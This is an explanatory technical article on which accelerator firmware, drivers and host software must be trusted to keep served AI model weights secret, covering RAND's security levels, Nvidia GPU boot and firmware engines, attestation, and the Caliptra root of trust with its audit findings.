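# Accelerator firmware, drivers and host software that must be trusted to protect served model weights

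## What has to be trusted when a model is served

A neural network's weights are the numbers set by training, and they encode nearly everything a large language model can do. To serve a model, a company loads a copy of its weights onto a server with several accelerators (chips built for neural network arithmetic, such as Nvidia and AMD GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium) and runs the model on users' requests. This computation is called inference, and the server is called an inference node. The node also runs a lot of code that the company did not write: chip firmware, drivers, libraries, operating systems, and software that divides the machine among customers. A bug or backdoor in much of this code could expose the weights.

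According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only its architecture and the computing power to run it. The thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Stealing the weights spares the thief the far greater cost of training an equivalent model, a reported $78 million in the case of GPT-4.

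### Why the weights are in plaintext

Encryption protects weights well while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network. Even for systems with modest security, RAND asks for 256-bit encryption in storage, with the keys in a key management system, and rules out sending plaintext weights over public or unencrypted channels.

Weights encrypted with an ordinary cipher such as AES must be decrypted before the model can use them. Inference consists largely of matrix multiplication, in which a layer with weight matrix W takes a vector x and computes y = Wx. Encryption destroys the arithmetic relation between the stored bits and the numbers in W, so multiplying the ciphertext by x would yield noise. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, therefore treats full access to the decrypted weights as a requirement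 of inference. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of Nvidia's H100 GPU, likewise concludes that code and data must end up as plaintext in device memory, the high-bandwidth memory packaged with the accelerator.

Homomorphic encryption would, in principle, let a server compute on model weights without decrypting them. The server adds and multiplies ciphertexts, and whoever holds the key can decrypt the result. But the ciphertexts are much larger than the numbers they encrypt, and one multiplication turns into many operations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that the technique was not mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference. They gave no measurements, but the commercial products they describe, from AWS, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all decrypt the data before computing on it.

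Those "confidential computing" products still do arithmetic on plaintext, so their name can mislead. NIST's *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, describes the technique as encrypting data while it is processed in memory. On a server processor, however, an AES engine in the memory controller decrypts data on its way into the chip, as Gu and colleagues explain. On the H100, the device memory itself holds plaintext, which is protected by keeping everything else out of that memory.

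### The trusted base and its layers

The trusted computing base, or trusted base, is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure or malice could expose the weights. "Trusted" means only that the secrecy of the weights depends on the component, whether or not anyone has examined it. Above the silicon, the trusted base of an inference node has seven layers:

- Device firmware runs on small processors inside the accelerator, where it starts the chip and manages its resources.
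- Board and host firmware starts the server's main processor, and part of it keeps running afterwards in a mode more privileged than the operating system. This layer includes the management controller (BMC), a separate small computer on the server board that can power, monitor and reflash the server remotely.
- The hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines and keeps them apart. It can assign a whole accelerator to one virtual machine, an arrangement called passthrough.
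- The host operating system runs the server itself, along with the operator's tools for storage, networking and monitoring.
- The kernel driver controls the accelerator from the most privileged part of an operating system. Under passthrough this is the guest operating system inside the virtual machine.
- The runtime library, such as Nvidia's CUDA, AMD's ROCm, Google's libtpu or Amazon's Neuron runtime, loads the weights and submits work to the accelerator.
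- The serving process receives requests and calls the runtime library, usually through a framework such as PyTorch with many dependencies of its own.

A lower layer can generally read the data in the layers above it. A kernel can read the memory of its processes, and an ordinary hypervisor can read the memory of its virtual machines. Device firmware fits this order less neatly because it controls the accelerator, not the server. It can still reach host memory through direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads and writes memory without going through the processor. The IOMMU, hardware that the hypervisor or operating system configures, limits which memory each device can reach through DMA.

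### The path of one copy

In a virtual machine with passthrough accelerators and no confidential computing, the serving process fetches the encrypted we weights file and needs a key to decrypt it. Usually, one key encrypts the weights, and a key management system holds a second key that encrypts the first. The process sends the encrypted key to this system, which checks the request against a policy and returns the decrypted key. The processor then decrypts the file into host memory.

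Next, the runtime library copies the weights, piece by piece, into a staging buffer, a region of host memory that the kernel driver has fixed in place and made accessible to the accelerator. The accelerator reads the buffer by direct memory access (DMA) over PCIe, the bus that connects it to the processor, and writes the data into device memory. The accelerator's compute cores fetch the weights from there repeatedly as the model generates text.

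| Where the copy is | Form | What can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and network | Ciphertext | Nothing without the key; with it, the key management system and any account that can use the key or edit its policy |
| Host memory | Plaintext | Serving process and its libraries; guest kernel and kernel driver; hypervisor; host operating system; host firmware; the BMC, by replacing host firmware; any device whose DMA the IOMMU does not block |
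| Staging buffer and PCIe bus | Plaintext | Everything in the row above; the accelerator and its firmware; any switch or probe on the bus |
| Device memory | Plaintext | Device firmware; programs running on the accelerator for the serving process; the serving process, runtime library and kernel driver; hypervisor, host operating system and host firmware, over the bus; the BMC, by replacing firmware; any other device with access to that memory |

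The first row can fail even if the node has no flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account at a cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, and makes a small policy edit that grants the right to decrypt them.

Gu and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2021 that reconstructed deep-learning models by snooping on memory and PCIe traffic. The accelerator also exposes a window onto its device memory over the PCIe bus. The kernel driver sets up the tables that determine which memory each program on the chip can reach. After the weights are loaded, plaintext copies can remain in buffers and file caches in host memory until other data overwrites them.

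### How much of the model one node holds

A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1 TB. RAND wrote in 2024 that some frontier models already took up that much or more, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at up to a few trillion parameters. Divided evenly over eight accelerators in one server, the 1 TB model takes up 125 GB on each. Nvidia and AMD both sell accelerators with more device memory than that, so a single server can hold a whole copy. The server that Gu and colleagues tested has eight H100s of 80 GB, or 640 GB in total, so it could hold this model only at lower precision. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 500 GB, or 62.5 GB on each accelerator.

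An operator can also spread a model over several nodes. With four nodes, each holds 250 GB, and an attacker who controls one gets a quarter of the weights. That quarter is more useful if it consists of complete layers or sub-networks than if it is a thin slice of every matrix. RAND warns that 25 percent of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities in a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only some of the sub-networks. A model can also perform well with just 4 bits kept of each weight, which would reduce the quarter in this example to 125 GB. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory. The nodes of a cluster also tend to run identical firmware, drivers and libraries, so an attacker who finds a flaw on one can probably use it on the others.

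### Five adversaries

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe inference as involving three parties who should not have to trust one another: the model owner, the user who supplies the data, and the service provider. Sorting attackers by where they start is more useful for seeing which layers are at risk.

An outsider gains code execution on the node over the network, for example through a bug in how the serving software parses input. If the attacker's code runs inside the serving process, it can read the weights immediately, so the security of the layers below hardly matters. If it runs in another program on the node, the outsider must first get past the kernel driver or the operating system kernel. Confidential computing gives little protection against a compromised serving process. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list parsing bugs inside the protected environment among the ways to lose confidential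 data.

A co-tenant is another customer on the same server. An attacker in this position already runs code there legitimately and tries to break the isolation between customers. The hypervisor isolates virtual machines from each other. Containers share one operating system, so they rely on the kernel and the kernel driver for isolation. Where two customers share one accelerator, the device firmware and the chip's own partitions have to separate them. Gu and colleagues point to published isolation problems in Nvidia's partitioning feature and to side channels through GPU caches.

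A rogue cloud operator doesn't need a vulnerability, because the operator already controls the host operating system, the hypervisor, the host firmware and the BMC. The adversary in Gu and colleagues' threat model, for example, can flash the GPU's firmware, move GPUs between virtual machines, and interfere with traffic between the processor and the GPU. An outsider who steals an operator's credentials has the same powers. Confidential computing is designed mainly to defend against this adversary, using confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host.

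Someone with physical access, tools and time can bypass the software and reach the memory modules, the PCIe bus and the flash chips that store firmware. Such attacks mainly target the hardware and the board and host firmware. Device memory is harder to reach because it sits in the same package as the chip. Gu and colleagues include tapping the bus among the attacks that Nvidia's design must withstand, but exclude opening the package to probe the memory, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

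The hardware vendor designs the accelerator and supplies its firmware, kernel driver and runtime library. A malicious vendor, or an intruder in the vendor's build systems, could ship a harmful update with a valid signature, and the node would accept it. Outsiders can inspect only some of this code. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia has published the source of its kernel modules and attestation tools, but most other parts of its confidential computing system are sealed in the chip or come only as binaries. A model owner has far fewer technical means of restricting the hardware vendor than of restricting a cloud operator.

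### RAND's security levels

RAND ranks security by the attackers a system can withstand. Its five levels, SL1 to SL5, are based on interviews with about thirty experts. They are benchmarks for calibration, and RAND says they are not a standard.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Measures for the weights, in part |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control and access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Encryption in storage and transit |
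| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Machines shared with no other organisation; interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output rate |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage only on an isolated network or in tamper-proof devices |

SL3 removes the co-tenant by giving the weights their own machines. The output limit at SL4 still works after the trusted base has failed. RAND suggests capping output at, for example, 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, which is 50 GB for a 1 TB model. At that rate a thief would need two years to extract 100 GB, the largest effective size that RAND's tenfold discount allows for that model. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each able to hold when all the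 others have failed. The seven layers of the trusted base do not meet this requirement, because a single compromised layer, such as the hypervisor, can expose the weights.

For confidential computing at SL4, RAND sets three conditions on the trusted execution environment (TEE), the area that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The TEE must resist physical attack, which GPU TEEs did not do in 2024. The key that encrypts the weights must originate in the TEE and never leave it. The TEE may run only signed code that auditors have already examined and that outputs nothing but the model's response. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude from the condition on keys that the key management system must also run inside the TEE, which rules out the cloud provider's ordinary key management service.

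At SL5, the weights themselves, not only their key, must stay inside the TEE whenever they are outside a completely isolated network. RAND envisions a device similar to a hardware security module (HSM), which is a sealed device that uses secret keys without releasing them. The new device's hardware would prevent it from doing anything except running or fine-tuning a model. RAND knew of no such device and considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. RAND also mistakenly specifies "Security Level 6" of the US standard FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels.

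RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework with five parallel levels for research know-how. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has done the main work of developing SL5, and wants AI companies to be able to reach the level by 2028 or 2029. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), turns RAND's idea into requirements for the accelerator. The chip must deny the host access to its memory, under a configuration that even a privileged host cannot override. It must also encrypt its links to other accelerators and protect its cores and memory against tampering. Current products fall short. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell generation still depend on a TEE in the server's main processor.

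Both RAND and the task force expect that companies may need government help, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private firms cannot provide SL5 by themselves. The task force's draft is narrower than RAND's scheme because it forbids any external network connection and is written mainly for a company that uses its models internally to automate research. RAND meant its HSM-like devices to cover services open to the public too, and the draft offers no substitute for the devices for such services.

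## Firmware inside the accelerator

Besides the cores that do a neural network's arithmetic, an Nvidia data-centre GPU contains several small processors that run Nvidia's firmware. They start the chip, check signatures, manage power and control access to memory. Some can reach the weights in device memory without going through the host.

Many of these processors belong to a family called Falcon. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, a Falcon is a microcontroller with its own instruction memory, data memory and small DMA engine. Newer ones may also include a core based on the open RISC-V design. The DMA engine can copy data between the Falcon and either device memory or host memory, and a protection unit limits which addresses the engine can use.

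Falcon firmware runs at one of three privilege levels. "Heavy secure" code, whose signature the hardware itself verifies, can reach "pretty much everything on the chip". "Light secure" and "non-secure" code have fewer rights, and neither can load until heavy secure code is running on another Falcon. This account describes the Ampere generation and earlier designs, though the documentation expects most of it to hold for later ones. (Turing, Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell are Nvidia generations, from oldest to newest. The H100 is a Hopper GPU.)

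### The main engines

Gu and colleagues identify four kinds of engine that matter for security on the H100. The runtime library in the table is CUDA.

| Engine | Work | Known senders of commands | Access to device memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and verifies the first firmware for the GSP | Kernel driver | None described |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Initialises the GPU and manages its resources | Kernel driver only | Reads and writes |
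| SEC2, a security processor | Verifies and decrypts incoming commands and data; wipes freed memory | Kernel driver and runtime library | Writes and erases |
| Copy engines | Move bulk data in and out of device memory | Kernel driver and runtime library | Read and write |

The FSP also gives access to the GPU's configuration settings, or "knobs". The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes knobs that control whether several virtual machines can share the GPU, whether confidential computing is on, and how the links to other GPUs work. Each knob has an active value for the current boot and a persistent value, stored on the board, that applies from the next boot.

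Gu and colleagues observed the GSP reading device memory in normal operation. When confidential computing is on, the kernel driver cannot read the protected part of device memory over the PCIe bus. Instead, it sends a request to the GSP, which encrypts the data and copies it to a staging buffer in host memory. Over the life of one virtual machine, they recorded 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP, 453 of them reads.

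SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it. The copy engines can both encrypt and decrypt, and the weights probably enter the GPU through them. This is an inference, because the code that manages bulk transfers is in Nvidia's closed runtime library, where Gu and colleagues could not trace it.

### What Nvidia documents and what researchers infer

Nvidia's public diagrams show the FSP, the GSP and SEC2 but explain little about them. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *About CE and SEC2*, a developer asked how the copy engines and SEC2 work together. The reply was that these are internal names for parts of the silicon and that Nvidia does not document them further.

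Gu and colleagues therefore worked out the roles indirectly. They added logging to Nvidia's open-source kernel driver, loaded modified libraries around the closed components, and compared the resulting traffic with Nvidia's patents. The traffic is direct evidence of what the driver sends to each engine and what comes back, but they had to infer what happens inside the GPU. The patents are uncertain evidence for this because their claims cover many possible designs.

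Public sources conflict on which engine sets up confidential mode and signs attestation reports. A 2023 talk at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, attributed both functions to the FSP, while the patents attribute them to SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because both engines lie inside the trusted boundary. That holds for someone deciding whether to trust Nvidia, but the difference matters when estimating how easily an attacker could reach these functions, because an ordinary CUDA program can open a channel to SEC2, whereas the known route to the FSP runs through the kernel driver.

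The kernel documentation expands FSP as "Foundation Security Processor", but Hubbard (2026), who works at Nvidia, calls it the "Firmware System Processor" in the kernel patch *Add FSP secure boot completion waiting*.

### How a Hopper GPU boots

Secure boot means refusing to run code that lacks a valid signature. On Hopper, each stage verifies the next one before starting it:

1. Some boards carry an external root-of-trust chip, Microchip's CEC1736. Where it is present, it checks the FSP's firmware.
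2. The FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power, independently of the host. It begins with code in a read-only boot ROM, which also checks the FSP's firmware.
3. The kernel driver waits until a register shows that the FSP has finished booting. It then unpacks two signed images that come with the driver and places them in host memory. The first, GSP-FMC, is a loader. The second, GSP-RM, is the resource manager that will run the GPU.
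4. The driver sends the FSP a "chain of trust" message. This contains the address of the GSP-FMC image, a SHA-384 hash of it, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and signature, and the address of the GSP's boot settings.
5. The FSP copies the GSP-FMC image, verifies its signature and, if the check succeeds, starts it.
6. GSP-FMC sets aside some device memory, copies GSP-RM into it and verifies that image too.
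7. GSP-FMC starts GSP-RM, which then exchanges commands and replies with the kernel driver. In confidential mode, the GSP and the driver also agree on encryption keys.

The order of the earliest stages comes from a forum post by an Nvidia engineer, which Gu and colleagues cite. According to the same post, the GSP starts SEC2, but the researchers could not confirm this because the handover happens inside the chip. The evidence for steps 3 to 5 is stronger because the open driver and the kernel documentation both show the driver's part in them.

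The host can alter the images while they are in its memory, so in steps 5 and 6 the GPU copies each image first and then verifies the copy. If it verified the original first, a malicious host could swap the image before the GPU copied it.

The public key in step 4 also comes from the driver. An attacker could sign a forged image with their own key and send the matching public key with it. To prevent this, the FSP must compare the key with something already fixed in the chip, such as a hash of Nvidia's key. The kernel documentation does not describe that comparison.

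A valid signature shows that Nvidia released a firmware image, but old releases with known bugs also have valid signatures. Whoever controls the driver package chooses which release to load. Under passthrough, the driver inside the virtual machine delivers the firmware. Nvidia says the Turing and Ampere generations added firmware revocation, which can block old releases, along with encrypted firmware and countermeasures against fault injection. In fault injection, an attacker disturbs a chip's operation, for example through its power supply, to make it skip a check.

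### Differences on Ampere and Blackwell

Ampere's boot process had more stages. SEC2's boot ROM verified a heavy secure program called the Booter, which then verified GSP-RM and started it on the GSP. The driver also had to extract other firmware from the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the GPU's board, and run each piece in the right order. Hopper replaced this sequence with a single message to the FSP. This removed two heavy secure programs from the boot path: the Booter and a VBIOS program that set up a write-protected region of memory. A flaw in either could have given an attacker nearly complete control of the chip.

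Sources differ on how the GSP is started on Blackwell. The Linux kernel documentation describes the same FSP sequence for Hopper and Blackwell, and Hubbard states that SEC2 is not involved. But Gu and colleagues found code in Nvidia's kernel driver that suggests SEC2 can also start the GSP from Blackwell onwards, in much the same way as the FSP does on Hopper. They think Nvidia is moving early security functions into SEC2. Both accounts could be correct if the startup sequence varies between Blackwell chips.

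The kernel documentation accompanies Nova, a new open-source driver for Nvidia GPUs. A message to the kernel developers' mailing list, archived by LWN, reported tests of Nova on Ampere and Blackwell cards from Nvidia's RTX line. Its author had not yet tested Hopper and had not begun work on data-centre Blackwell. For Hopper, experiments by Gu and colleagues on an H100 supply the missing evidence. The boot path of the Blackwell GPUs that serve large models is less certain, and the kernel documentation does not cover later generations.

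### How driver code moved into a closed image

GSP-RM does work that used to run on the server's main processor. According to Nvidia's documentation for driver 550.78, the GSP can take over GPU initialisation and management from the host driver, which can improve performance because the GSP has faster access to the hardware. Turing was the first generation with a GSP. Driver 550.78 used the GSP by default on the A100 and H100, and Nvidia's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware* for driver 595.80 describes it as the default on every GPU that supports it.

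This move made the code harder to inspect. Code in a host driver runs on an ordinary processor, where an administrator can disassemble it, trace its execution and log its memory accesses, even if the vendor keeps the source secret. These methods do not work on code inside the GSP. Gu and colleagues could see the messages entering and leaving the GSP but could not watch the firmware run.

Nvidia's open-source kernel driver depends on this closed firmware. The driver does not support a GPU without a GSP, according to an error message quoted in the forum thread *GT 1030 not supported by the 580 kernel driver*. Nouveau, an older open-source driver, also relies on Nvidia's firmware image for recent GPUs. Tabi (2025), in *Add support for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs*, explains how to install the firmware for Nouveau patches that boot GSP-RM version 570.144 on those two generations. An operator can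 therefore read or even replace the kernel driver but will still run firmware whose source code only Nvidia can inspect.

The firmware is also large. A package built from Debian's sources for driver 580.142 contains the GSP files for all supported GPUs, which take up 103,137 KiB (about 106 MB) when installed and 75 MB as a compressed download. The installed size is 70 percent larger than in Debian's package for driver 550.163.01, where it was 60,698 KiB. Each file serves one or more generations of GPU, so a single H100 loads an image smaller than the total. These figures also do not separate code from data. Nvidia has since released newer drivers, including versions 595.91.07 and 610.57.04, which UbuntuHandbook's *NVIDIA 610.57.04 Released with Many Game Fixes* (2026) reported in August 2026.

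The firmware and the driver have to match. When Nvidia contributed GSP firmware to Linux's shared firmware collection, Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reported that the interface between firmware and driver was not stable, so new driver versions came with revised firmware. Nova has the same problem, so Popple's *Add base files for r570.144 firmware bindings* limits it to one firmware version for now, with a more stable interface planned for later. While the interface keeps changing, an operator who wants a firmware fix also has to install a new driver, and an auditor has to examine each release afresh.

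### What a flaw in each engine would expose

A flaw in the FSP's signature check would let an attacker run altered firmware on the GSP, making all later checks unreliable. If the flaw were in the boot ROM, Nvidia could not correct the code on chips already sold, because the ROM is immutable. The FSP's advantage is that it processes little input. The kernel documentation describes only two kinds of request to it, one for booting the GSP and one for reading or changing the knobs.

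A flaw in the GSP's firmware would expose more than a flaw in any other engine that runs while the model serves users. The GSP can read device memory, and in confidential mode it holds the secret from which all the session keys are derived. An attacker who took it over could probably copy the weights directly or decrypt them as they crossed the bus. The GSP also processes much more input than the FSP. Gu and colleagues extracted 1,588 types of GSP command from Nvidia's development kit, and a mistake in how the firmware handles any of them could let an attacker in.

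Only the kernel driver can send those commands, so an attacker would usually need control of the kernel first. If one customer has the whole GPU and confidential computing is off, that attacker can already read the weights through the driver, and a GSP flaw gives them little more. The flaw matters more when several customers share a GPU, because the attacker could use it to reach another customer's memory.

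It also matters when a malicious host attacks a confidential virtual machine. The host cannot forge the encrypted commands, but Gu and colleagues found that the command queue's headers remain in plaintext in memory the host can change. They concluded that a host could alter these headers to reorder, repeat or drop commands. They did not report taking over the GSP this way, but the finding means that its firmware still processes some input from an untrusted host.

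More attackers could reach a flaw in SEC2, because user programs can send it commands through CUDA. In confidential mode, SEC2 wipes device memory that a program has freed. If the wipe failed, the GPU's next user might be able to read what remained of the weights. Gu and colleagues found that a malicious host could tamper with SEC2's signal that a wipe is complete, because SEC2 cannot encrypt the signal and leaves it unprotected in shared memory.

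The copy engines move data in bulk, so a flaw in them could leak the weights quickly. With confidential computing off, a copy engine writes plaintext to host memory whenever a program with access to the data requests it. When confidential computing is on, the engine encrypts everything that leaves the protected part of device memory. A flaw that bypassed this encryption would put unencrypted weights in a staging buffer that the host can read.

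### Evidence about the firmware's quality

Outsiders can say little about how well Nvidia has written this firmware. The problems that Gu and colleagues found and reported to Nvidia's security team concern unprotected metadata, completion signals and timing. Their method could not have revealed a programming error that stayed inside the GSP, so the absence of such errors from their paper is weak evidence that the firmware has none. Vendor security bulletins are similarly limited, because they list only flaws that someone has found, and few people outside Nvidia can look for them. Independent researchers can examine even less of the firmware where Nvidia encrypts it.

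The researchers saw one sign of improvement. Earlier versions of the kernel driver signed memory-wiping commands with a key also used for other purposes. Newer versions have separate keys for wiping, which limits the damage if one key leaks.

Another possible indicator is the programming language. Memory-safe languages rule out many of the errors in which a program reads or writes outside its own data, a common cause of serious vulnerabilities in C code. Nvidia engineers are writing Nova in Rust, a memory-safe language, and Hubbard's patch adds a Rust module that waits for the FSP to finish booting. But Nova runs on the host, so its language doesn't tell us which language the code inside the GPU uses. Popple's patch shows that Nova's developers generate their Rust definitions from C header files, so Nvidia evidently defines the interface to the GSP in C, though the firmware behind it may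 use another language.

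## Roots of trust and measured boot, including Caliptra

Secure boot accepts old signed releases as well as new ones, so outsiders can't tell which one the chip loaded. Measured boot records a cryptographic hash of each piece of code before it runs, and the chip can later sign a statement of those hashes, called an attestation. A key management system can withhold the key that decrypts a model's weights until an accelerator attests to firmware that the model owner accepts.

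No earlier code can check the first code a chip runs, so the chip depends on a root of trust. This is usually a small program in read-only memory (ROM), together with a secret and cryptographic circuits. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* classifies code in ROM as hardware because nobody can change it after manufacture.

### From a device secret to a certificate

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a scheme from the standards body Trusted Computing Group, ties a chip's cryptographic keys to the firmware it runs:

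1. During manufacture, the chip receives a random number that no other chip has, the Unique Device Secret.
2. At power-on, the ROM computes a hash of the first layer of firmware.
3. The ROM feeds the device secret and the hash into a one-way function, which produces a new secret, the Compound Device Identifier (CDI).
4. From the CDI, the ROM derives a private key and a matching public key.
5. The ROM signs a certificate that contains the public key and the firmware's hash. It signs with the chip's own identity key, for which the manufacturer has issued a certificate.
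6. The ROM hides the device secret, passes the CDI and the new private key to the first layer, and starts it. That layer then repeats the process for the next one.

If H is the hash function and F the one-way function, the first two layers receive:

CDI₁ = F(device secret, H(firmware₁))

CDI₂ = F(CDI₁, H(firmware₂))

A toy version shows what happens when one byte changes. Suppose the first layer of firmware has three bytes. Its hash is the first byte plus twice the second plus three times the third, modulo 97. Each new secret is the previous secret multiplied by the hash, also modulo 97. The device secret is 58, and the second layer, which stays the same, has a hash of 11.

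| Step | Original firmware | One byte changed |
|---|---|---|
| First layer's bytes | 10, 20, 30 | 10, 21, 30 |
| Hash of the first layer | 43 | 45 |
| CDI₁ (58 × hash) | 69 | 88 |
| CDI₂ (CDI₁ × 11) | 80 | 95 |

The change alters the first layer's secret and every secret after it, including those of unchanged layers. In the toy version, anyone who knows the CDI and the hash can work backwards to the device secret. Real functions prevent this, and a small change to the input gives an apparently unrelated output. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "a" begins with ca978112, and that of "b" begins with 3e23e816.

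Altered firmware cannot sign with the original firmware's key. It can sign with its own key, but that key's certificate contains the hash of the altered firmware. A malicious layer could still report a false hash for the layer above it. To catch this, the verifier would have to detect that the malicious layer's own hash, which the layer below recorded, is wrong.

### How a verifier questions a device

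The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF, defines how one component requests another's identity and measurements. The requester is often the host or its management controller, and the device responds. They first negotiate a protocol version and algorithms. The requester fetches the device's certificates and checks that they lead back to the manufacturer, then sends a random number and requests the measurements. The device returns them with a signature that also covers the random number, so an attacker can't replay an old response.

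The host may be the adversary. It can block these messages but cannot forge the device's signature. It could, however, forward the requests to a different accelerator with sound firmware. To prevent this, the requester and the device can agree on encryption keys during the exchange, with the device signing its part, so that only the device that signed can read what the requester sends afterward. Nvidia's GPUs deliver their attestation reports through SPDM, and Jon Peddie Research lists support for the protocol among the security features of AMD's MI455X.

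SPDM has lacked a standard way for a data centre's operator or customers to give a device an identity separate from the manufacturer's, so each vendor's hardware needed its own integration. According to CHIPS Alliance (2026), an open hardware group, engineers from Google and AMD have specified a common method. It uses vendor-defined messages for now, but they expect it to become part of SPDM 1.5.

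The verifier also needs reference values, which are the expected hashes. Vendors usually publish these in a signed file called a reference integrity manifest. The model owner, or someone acting for the owner, must decide which of the listed releases to accept, since a manifest can list a release in which researchers later find a flaw.

Reference values can be coarse. A management controller's firmware, for example, contains many software packages but ships as one signed image, and attestation covers only the whole image. CHIPS Alliance describes a proposal from engineers at Microsoft and KonaSense to measure each package separately and list it in a public log. A verifier could then check a single package without relying on a hash of the whole image.

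If the firmware's source code is public and always compiles to the same image, anyone can build the firmware and compare hashes. For a closed image such as the one on Nvidia's GSP, a matching hash shows only that the chip loaded something the vendor listed.

### What Caliptra does at boot

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that companies can build into processors, accelerators and other data-centre chips. Russinovich, Microsoft Azure's chief technology officer, and his colleague Bryan Kelly presented it in 2022 as joint work with AMD, Google and Nvidia that would provide "trustworthy and easily verifiable attestation". SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* gives a slightly different history, in which Google and Microsoft wanted different roots of trust, AMD brought the requests together, and Nvidia joined later. The four companies now govern the project, and major technical decisions need a three-quarters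 vote, according to the CHIPS Alliance's 2025 slide deck *Caliptra*.

The core contains a RISC-V processor, ROM, cryptographic circuits and a vault for keys that software cannot read. The project's specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, describes a "passive" mode in which the core works alongside the chip's existing boot process:

1. Caliptra's ROM and the surrounding chip's own ROM start when the power comes on.
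2. Caliptra's hardware decrypts the device secret stored in the chip's fuses, derives the first identity key from it, and erases the decrypted copy.
3. The surrounding chip's ROM passes Caliptra its firmware. Caliptra's ROM checks the signature, measures the firmware and starts it.
4. The surrounding chip's ROM measures the chip's first piece of firmware and gives Caliptra the hash before running it. Each piece of firmware then does the same for the next.
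5. When a verifier asks for an attestation, Caliptra signs the collected measurements.

Caliptra's ROM can store at most eight measurements before Caliptra's firmware starts. If the surrounding chip sends more than eight, attestation must stay off until the next cold reset, so that the chip never signs an incomplete list of measurements.

In passive mode, Caliptra records and reports what the surrounding chip loads, but the chip does its own signature checks. Caliptra's certificates also state whether debugging is locked, which matters for the weights because debug features can expose a chip's internal data. Unlocking debugging changes the derived keys, as a firmware change would.

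Someone who copied the device secret in the factory could impersonate the chip. Caliptra therefore lets the chip's owner burn fresh random data into two 16-byte sets of fuses. At the next reset, the chip derives a new identity from the device secret and this data, which the thief doesn't have. The owner has to register the new identity over a channel that the thief can't intercept. CHIPS Alliance leaves the procedure optional.

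### The 2.x subsystem

Version 2.0, dated April 2025 in the project's roadmap, added a larger subsystem around the core. The subsystem includes a second processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), which runs firmware specific to each chip. It also has controllers for the fuses and for the chip's life cycle, from manufacture to field use.

In subsystem mode, Caliptra controls which firmware may run. Another component on the board, typically a management controller, sends Caliptra's firmware to it. After checking and starting this firmware, Caliptra authenticates a manifest for the rest of the chip and then the MCU's firmware. The MCU fetches the remaining images and requests Caliptra's authorisation for each one. The component that sends the firmware can withhold it, but can't get an altered image past the signature checks unless they have a flaw.

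The complete subsystem has 1,640,145 logic gates, according to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure infrastructure blog. About 62 percent of them are in the cryptographic accelerators, the key vault and the circuits that move keys. At four transistors per gate, the subsystem would have about 6.6 million transistors, under 0.01 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. There is still a lot to audit, since Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells software for finding hardware flaws, counted more than 300,000 lines in the hardware design. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), a study that used AI agents to look for bugs in roots of trust, counted about 37,000 more lines of Rust in the core's firmware.

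A chip's identity has to last for as long as the chip is in service, but a large quantum computer could break elliptic-curve signatures and let an attacker forge that identity. Caliptra 2.x therefore signs each certificate twice, once with an elliptic curve and once with ML-DSA-87, which NIST standardised to resist quantum computers. Version 1.0 could already check firmware signatures made with LMS, an older quantum-resistant scheme.

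Version 2.1 added ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant method for agreeing on encryption keys. CHIPS Alliance (2025) states that the ML-DSA and ML-KEM circuits both have defences against side channels. It also states that both protect against attackers who record encrypted data now to decrypt it later, though strictly only ML-KEM does this, while ML-DSA protects against future forgeries.

### Flaws in Caliptra

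Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to review Caliptra's firmware in August and September 2023. The review covered version 0.9, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023). Two consultants spent 30 person-days on it and reported 26 findings. Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues rated two of the findings high risk, five medium, six low and thirteen informational in *Caliptra Security Assessment* (2023).

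One high-risk flaw was that Caliptra didn't properly lock a hashing circuit it shared with the surrounding chip. A malicious chip component could have made Caliptra verify a clean firmware image but run a malicious one, putting unsigned code inside the root of trust. The other high-risk flaw was in the code that derives identities for other parts of the chip. Creating one identity could change the keys of another, so an attestation's signature no longer matched its certificate.

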